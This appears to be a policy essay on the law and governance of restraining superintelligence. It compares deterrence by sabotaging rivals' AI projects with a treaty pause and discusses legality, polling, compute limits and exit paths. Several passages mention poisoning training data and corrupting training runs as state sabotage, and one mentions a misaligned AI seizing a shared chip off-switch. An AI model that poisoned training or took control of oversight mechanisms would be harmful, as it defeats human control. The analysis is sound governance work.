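Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, give three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or the state using force is acting in self-defence. States sometimes break the rule, but it seems to matter. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, think it is part of the reason few states now declare war.

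Article 2(4) covers threats, so MAIM has a legal problem even if nobody attacks. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that a stated readiness to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. The United States could therefore lawfully threaten to bomb a Chinese datacenter only if bombing it would be lawful.

Self-defence is the obvious justification, but Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that starts a recursion hasn't attacked anyone. Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and say a state may never strike first. Others, including the US and British governments, accept force against an imminent attack. They often start from a test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out after British forces burned the American steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. The need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving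 no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Very few governments accept preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is not yet imminent.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect what they call "preventive sabotage". To a lawyer, "preventive" suggests the kind of self-defence claim with the weakest legal support. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter.

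### Spoiling a training run

Much of the sabotage envisaged under MAIM would be far milder than bombing. The best-known guide to the law on it is the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by lawyers convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It counts a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. The manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet, which broke machinery, was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. Corn and Jensen note that no state has called Stuxnet even a use of force. They think that poisoning an AI system's data, which breaks nothing, is unlikely to count as one.

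Sabotage below the level of force can still be illegal. International law prohibits a state from coercing another over matters the other has the right to decide, such as its economic policy. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without coercing anyone. France says it can, while Britain says international law contains no such rule for cyberspace.

Corn and Jensen argue that whether sabotage is coercive depends on its intended outcome. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate what China did, that might be illegal coercion, whereas a carefully designed operation that only impeded China's progress might not be. On this reasoning, a government that secretly spoiled a training run to buy time would have a better legal case than one that spoiled it to make China give up recursions. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to signal that a rival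 should give up recursions, and that signal makes sabotage useful as deterrence but harder to defend in law.

| Action | Likely legal status | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying a project's files | No general ban on spying | Whether entering the network violates sovereignty |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably below the level of force | Whether it coerces the target state |
| Malware that burns out thousands of chips | Probably force | Whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack |
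| A missile strike on a datacenter | Force, and very probably an armed attack | Whether the attacker could claim self-defence |

An armed attack gives the victim a right to reply with force. A missile strike could therefore give the state racing for superintelligence a lawful reason to retaliate with military force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger this right, so it might also claim the right in response to burned-out chips.

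### "Unilateral and coercive"

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND call threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage it helps maintain some balance of power. They think sabotage can be a proportionate response to a rival that might escape nuclear deterrence.

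This is hard to defend legally. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, and so to justify a response in self-defence. However, they were writing about AI development in general, while Hendrycks and Khoja are mainly worried about a recursion.

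The best legal argument for MAIM probably comes from the *Tallinn Manual*. Most of its experts would let a state act before an attack if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. A recursion might well be that last chance. But a company automating its research is weak evidence that its government is committed to an attack. And if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge from a thousand incremental steps, it would be hard to tell which one was the last chance.

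The moral argument for sabotage is stronger than the legal one, since it seems unreasonable to make a state wait to be attacked if the attack would end its independence. The argument is strongest when a government has taken over the project, announced that it wants dominance, and refused inspections. It is much weaker when the target is a company training models to sell and the saboteur hasn't yet asked to inspect its work, because sabotage would certainly harm the company's owners and customers to prevent a danger that is only possible.

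Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no rival can trust assurances of peaceful use. If they are right, a government with innocent plans could do little to avoid becoming a legitimate target, except by giving up its project or opening it to inspection. Both sides could also use the argument at once, each calling its own project defensive and the other's a bid for dominance.

A state that acts because it fears a rival will lose control of its AI needs a different legal defence, because there is no attacker. The closest doctrine is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule if nothing else would avert a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian oil tanker outside British territorial waters, to burn off the oil, and no government protested. An escaping superintelligence would be a much stronger reason to act, but the ICJ requires the peril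 to be more than a possibility. Many lawyers also doubt that necessity can ever excuse force against another state, so it might cover hacking a datacenter but probably not bombing one.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as governments grasp the danger, and norms on striking nuclear sites may have loosened since 1981. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran's nuclear sites, G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, although Russia and China condemned the attacks. But Iran had accepted treaty limits on its nuclear work, and the day before the bombing began, the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations. No state has accepted a comparable limit on AI research.

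### What a treaty would make lawful

A pause would supply that limit. A member that secretly trained a forbidden model would be breaking international law, and the wronged states could respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that are normally illegal but permitted to make a violator comply. Corrupting the training run might qualify, so a pause could legalize some of the sabotage that is hard to justify under MAIM. Members could also consent to military enforcement, as MIRI's draft agreement asks them to, though a member might withdraw its consent once it became the target.

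None of this applies to non-members, because a treaty's members can't give one another permission to bomb a state that hasn't joined. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. The reader knew of no treaty that allowed force against a non-signatory that hadn't attacked first, and thought Israel's bombing of Osirak was right but unlawful. MIRI's draft agreement has the same gap as MAIM in its legal case for striking non-members.

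A datacenter hidden in a country with a weak government would be a particularly awkward case. The United States and some other governments claim a right to attack armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Applying this doctrine to a company would stretch it far, because training a model is not an attack. Terranova (2023), writing about the doctrine and non-state actors' use of AI, suggests removing "unable", which would better protect a government that was trying but failing to stop a dangerous project on its territory.

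The Security Council could impose AI limits on states that have not agreed to them. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, whether or not the state had signed the relevant treaties. The Council could also authorise force to uphold AI limits. But each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so it could authorise force against Brazil, for example, but not against Russia.

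### Who gets a say

Barnett and Scher list "limited cooperation needed" as an advantage of their Threat of Sabotage scenario and "international legitimacy" as an advantage of a Halt. Deterrence can start quickly because nobody has to agree to it. An American president can authorise covert sabotage by signing a secret document, and in exceptional cases need tell only eight members of Congress. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, normally after public hearings. China's legislature also ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so ratification there would show little about what Chinese people want.

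Under deterrence, a country's influence depends on its ability to sabotage. North Korea's hackers might give it more say over superintelligence than Nigeria or Brazil, even though a loss of control would endanger all three. A pause would let Nigeria and Brazil negotiate before joining, but in MIRI's version the United States and China would each hold a veto afterwards.

Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty make a similar complaint. The treaty recognises the five states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five promised to pursue disarmament, but more than fifty years later they still have their weapons. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

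An AI pause would be fairer in one respect, since nobody would be allowed a superintelligence. But the United States and China would keep the best existing models, most of the chips and the expertise, while countries that had hoped to catch up would have to stop far behind them. Sharing access to AI infrastructure, as MIRI proposes, would help if the leading countries kept their word. MAIM is fairer on this point because it lets everyone continue ordinary AI development.

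Many people outside the leading countries may want that development. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### What voters say they want

In the United States, several recent polls show large majorities for holding superintelligence back. Some of the sponsors have an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, ran the survey behind its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from another policy group, the AI Policy Institute. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact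 How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports one by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a survey that Politico commissioned in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany.

| Poll | Sample and date | Proposal, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% chose one or the other |
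| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI before its developer has shown that it can be controlled | 82% in favour, 8% against |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, in Irtafax | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries, 13–15 September 2026 | AI is good enough, so pause to reduce risks; or continue for major benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
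| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

Poll answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China.

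People in other countries may be more willing to fall behind. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the six countries Politico polled would accept this for a safer approach. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, however, almost half said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Voters seem to support a condition on superintelligence much more firmly than a halt to frontier development, and many Americans may support even that condition only if China accepts it too.

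The Future of Life Institute also asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a very close second. MAIM would leave much of the decision to intelligence agencies and armed forces, and MIRI's draft would leave it to a council on which two governments hold vetoes, so neither quite matches what the respondents wanted. The results don't show whether voters would accept sabotage or airstrikes to enforce a limit.

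### Why consent affects how long restraint lasts

MAIM's defenders can fairly say that fear works without anyone's approval, but a government that sees a limit as imposed on it will probably look for a way out. Germany had almost no part in negotiating the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted its armed forces, and within a few years it was secretly evading those restrictions. Japan did negotiate the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. It broadly kept to that ratio for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented it as an insult, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan's consent seems to have made the limit last longer, though the unfair terms helped to end it.

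Both AI regimes also need help from people they can't easily coerce. Blocking a rival's chip supply requires the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales, and catching forbidden research may require an engineer to report a colleague. They are more likely to help enforce a rule they think is fair. Covert sabotage needs fewer helpers, which is an advantage while it stays secret.

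Public ratification gives a pause only limited protection against a change of government. President Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor abandoned it within three years. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and the treaty lasted thirty years, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking Congress.

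## How each regime would end

Advocates of deterrence and of a pause don't want either to be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". Barnett and Scher would keep a Halt in place for as long as the world needs, which could be years, decades or centuries. A regime that worked well for five years and then collapsed into a race would only have postponed the danger, so the comparison depends partly on how each would end.

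### The planned endings

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that ordinary AI will ease tensions by making countries richer and more dependent on one another. States could then allow a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. People would have to inspect the work as it went along, which would slow it greatly.

Barnett and Scher defer most decisions about how a Halt would end, but they suggest that the end might include an international scientific project to develop advanced AI cautiously. The two endings are quite similar, since both involve a supervised project that several countries have accepted. They differ mainly in what has to happen first. Barnett and Scher want "justified confidence" that development won't cause a catastrophe, and they say the field still lacks even a theoretical roadmap for getting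 it.

The standard for ending MAIM may be just as demanding. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerated risk of losing control of AI to stay near that level. But they say that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking disaster. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below three in a million, researchers would need about a million independent recursions without a failure. Even showing that it was below 1% would take about 300. The evidence would have to come mostly from theory, as it did for the bomb, and Barnett and Scher say the theory is missing.

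AI might speed this up by doing the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues think that could work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but they warn that early systems might be too weak or might not be trustworthy. A pause would also prevent researchers from building stronger systems that could help. Barnett and Scher therefore ask under what conditions one secure, closely monitored project could continue during a moratorium. Members would probably argue about this exception almost as fiercely as about ending the pause.

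The two regimes would settle disagreements about safety differently. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China each have a veto, so the limits would stay if only one of them thought superintelligence was safe. That country could wait or withdraw. World leaders might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the limits, which would give them more to disagree about.

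With no council to decide when a MAIM standoff ends, any state capable of serious sabotage, including Russia, could object to the supervised recursion. A government that went ahead anyway would risk losing its project to attacks. MAIM's planned ending therefore needs an agreement at least as ambitious as a pause, covering supervision, a safety standard and the division of the gains. States could put off negotiating that agreement under MAIM, but they would eventually have to reach it.

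### A limit that weakens every year

A fixed limit on training computation weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will have fallen by a factor of *r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, although one important input comes from only two families of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' estimated capabilities with their training computation and release dates. Its central estimate is 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. A different calculation, using only models that were at the frontier when released, gives about 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

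The last column below shows how long developers would need to become efficient enough to train a dangerous model within the limit in MIRI's draft. It is based on the illustrative assumption that training such a model with today's methods would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the limit.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Fall after five years | Time until the limit permits the dangerous model |
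|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 243 times | 6.3 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | About 530 times | 5.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 times | About 7,800 times | 3.9 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models only | 9 times | About 59,000 times | 3.1 years |

These figures are much less certain than they look. Over five years, a yearly range of 1 to 50 compounds to 1 to more than 300 million. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or about two years' worth of progress.

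Governments could keep lowering the limit, but that would get harder. To offset five years of threefold annual improvement, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could reach in about a week. They would also have to shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster to less computing power than one high-end gaming card has. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring people's own computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

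Restrictions on research, like those in MIRI's draft, would slow the fall itself. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. If restrictions reduced the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the thousandfold margin in the example would last 17 years, and at 1.2 it would last 38. Making the training limit ten times stricter would add only about two years at the threefold rate. For a pause that has to last decades, slowing research matters much more than choosing exactly the right limit.

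Capping computation might itself slow the research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scales, and the computation used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If this is right, the past rate of progress depended heavily on growing computing budgets and wouldn't continue under a fixed cap. The evidence relies on extrapolation, though, and Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that a chip shortage would instead push researchers to use chips more efficiently.

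MAIM has no comparable restrictions on research, so its defenders should expect improvement to continue at nearly the full rate. Suppose a recursion would need 100,000 H100s today and that this number also fell by a factor of three each year. After five years, about 400 would be enough. Satellites could not reliably detect so few, and saboteurs would have many more possible targets. A standoff meant to last "some years" probably could not last much longer than that.

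### Endings that nobody plans

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover it. Refusal to accept inspectors and weak enforcement are reversible, but algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. A pause that lapsed for two years over a political quarrel could therefore resume with the same treaty and inspectors, but its training limit would be nine times weaker if algorithms had become three times as efficient each year.

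A secret breakout could permanently damage either regime. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The files for the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government would therefore struggle to prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, and an attack after training might not destroy the model.

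Suspicion alone could end a pause. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who was fairly sure that a rival was cheating might abandon the agreement, even if the rival was innocent.

Sabotage and monitoring could each stop working. Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs would eventually run out of methods, as each side used up its best ones and repaired the weaknesses that attacks had exposed. Inspectors could miss forbidden training if developers learned to disguise it. The last resort would be a missile strike if cyberattacks failed, or switching off the chips if monitoring failed. Switching off the chips would take away AI services that people already use.

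War would probably end both regimes. Delaney points out that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in America would seem less outlandish. Inspectors would presumably have to leave. A war might slow AI for a while by cutting off Taiwanese chips, but it would give both governments a strong reason to build whatever might win it.

Peacetime politics is a bigger problem for a Halt. Barnett and Scher say a Halt would need to withstand changes of government better than the 2015 Iran agreement did. MAIM has an advantage here because a new US president can't withdraw from China's threats. But those threats depend on China's leaders, who could decide that stopping superintelligence wasn't worth a war. Even if they didn't announce that decision, the threats would no longer restrain the United States once Washington guessed it.

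A pause might never be lifted. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and promised to review it by 1990. In 1994 it accepted a cautious method that scientists had developed for setting catch limits. The moratorium is still in force, because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority and many members oppose whaling whatever the scientists say. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

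An AI pause could get stuck in the same way. A government that was behind might keep calling the safety evidence inadequate to gain time to catch up, and with a veto it could block the pause from ending indefinitely. Some pauses do end as planned. Biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under agreed safety rules the following year, but they were a small community with similar aims. To someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, a pause that lasts too long is a far smaller mistake than one that ends too soon. An overlong pause would still be a serious loss to people whose diseases better AI might have cured.

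### From threats to an agreement

Several writers expect deterrence to lead to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting verification. Delaney thinks that if MAIM succeeds, the United States and China will negotiate a peaceful solution that includes a long joint slowdown. He argues that a China frightened enough to attack American AI would probably also be willing to limit its own, and that American leaders could make slowing down look less like surrender by saying they were doing it because of their own safety worries.

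Getting from threats to a pause would take roughly these steps:

1. Each government concludes that it can't safely win a race, and knows that the other has concluded the same.
2. They tell each other which activities they would attack.
3. They declare their datacenters and let inspectors in.
4. Each accepts the limits that it demands of the other.
5. They agree on who can order a project to stop and on what would end the limits.

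MAIM's defenders already recommend much of the first three. The fourth is harder, because a government can threaten its rival's AI projects without wanting to give up its own. Whether it changes its mind may depend on the kind of warning that alarmed it. Barnett and Scher ask how a warning about misaligned AI would differ from one about the balance of power. A warning about misaligned AI is more likely to make a government limit its own work. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small warning of this kind, but the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to two months later includes no limits on development.

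The agreement at the end of this process might not be a pause. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the standoff to give way to a "more verifiably stable deterrence regime". In Delaney's version of the case for MAIM, the United States and China slowly increase their AI capabilities together while the threat of sabotage remains. In both cases superintelligence would keep getting closer. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, want the process to lead to an Off Switch and then a Halt.

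Waiting also makes a pause harder to enforce. If governments spent five years in a standoff before agreeing to a limit, and efficiency improved threefold a year, dangerous training would need 243 times less computation than at the start. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand so they could hide some. MAIM could still be a useful step toward a pause, but only if governments moved on to the pause quickly.

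### Whether threats would spoil the talks

The contrary view is that sabotage destroys the trust an agreement requires. Inspectors need access to the places a saboteur would most like to reach. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it kept them out until late 2002. A country that had lost several training runs to foreign hackers would be at least as suspicious of foreign inspectors in its datacenters.

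Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that rivals rarely trust each other when they start negotiating, which is why verification exists. The history of missiles in Europe gives them some support. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new American missiles there and offered talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles began arriving in 1983. But in 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and allowed inspections on each other's soil. Historians disagree about how much credit belongs to the deployment and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in between.

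NATO made its threat openly, said what might lead it to withdraw the threat, and destroyed nothing during the talks. A government that covertly sabotages a rival offers it no terms. A public threat tied to an offer of mutual limits seems considerably more likely to produce an agreement than a secret campaign against a rival's training runs. If so, MAIM's defenders should want governments to open negotiations before they resort to sabotage.

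### Delaney's three futures

Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage escalates into a nuclear war, MAIM succeeds and leads to the negotiated slowdown, or China doesn't interfere and the United States builds superintelligence alone. He values the slowdown as the chance of solving alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. He values the third outcome as the chance of solving alignment without that time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

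The choice between MAIM and a race depends partly on how much a slowdown would improve the chance of solving alignment and on the risk of nuclear war under MAIM. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official values a US-dominated future at 100, a shared one at 80, and either nuclear war or uncontrolled superintelligence at 0. If the slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 30% to 60%, its expected value is 48, before counting the risk of war, and the race's is 30. The official should then prefer MAIM unless it brings more than a 37.5% risk of nuclear war. But if alignment is fairly easy and the slowdown raises the chance only from 85% to 90%, the race is worth 85 and the slowdown 72, so the official should prefer the race even if MAIM carries no risk of war. A Chinese official would value the two futures very differently.

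Delaney acknowledges other possibilities, such as a limited war or a race that nobody wins. Another is a joint slowdown that governments negotiate without the threat of sabotage. It would be worth the same 48 and presumably carry less risk of war, so an official who preferred MAIM to a race should prefer a negotiated slowdown to MAIM if the two were equally achievable. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a negotiated slowdown is as achievable as MAIM.

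### Arrangements that combine the two

MIRI's draft already combines an agreement with the threat of force. *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with the threat and adds cooperation, suggesting that states could make MAIM more stable with joint off-switches. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" might be. One possibility is that the United States and China would each be able to switch off the other's declared AI chips, which would come back on only if both agreed.

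A false alarm would then leave chips idle for a while instead of destroying a datacenter, and no one would have to fire a missile. But the switch would work only on chips that inspectors knew about. A government planning to cheat would try to disable it, though inspectors who noticed the tampering would have an early warning. Barnett and Scher also worry that hackers or a misaligned AI could seize control of the switch. And because using it would do so little damage, either government might be tempted to use it in a trade dispute.

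States could go further and put most frontier chips in a few shared facilities that any member could shut down. This would make it much harder to run a secret project on those chips, but whoever controlled the facilities would have enormous power. Barnett and Scher already think centralised control of computing creates a major risk of authoritarianism, and shared facilities would need strong safeguards against a takeover by their managers.

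Governments can start preparing before they choose a regime. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM, along with more work on alignment, which could shorten any pause. Barnett thinks governments could preserve their ability to restrain AI at relatively small cost if they acted soon. Some of these preparations could serve either regime. For example, inspectors could use a shared register of AI chips to decide which sites to visit under a pause, though saboteurs could also use it to choose targets under MAIM. Governments would probably have to agree on how they could use the register before any of them filled it in honestly.
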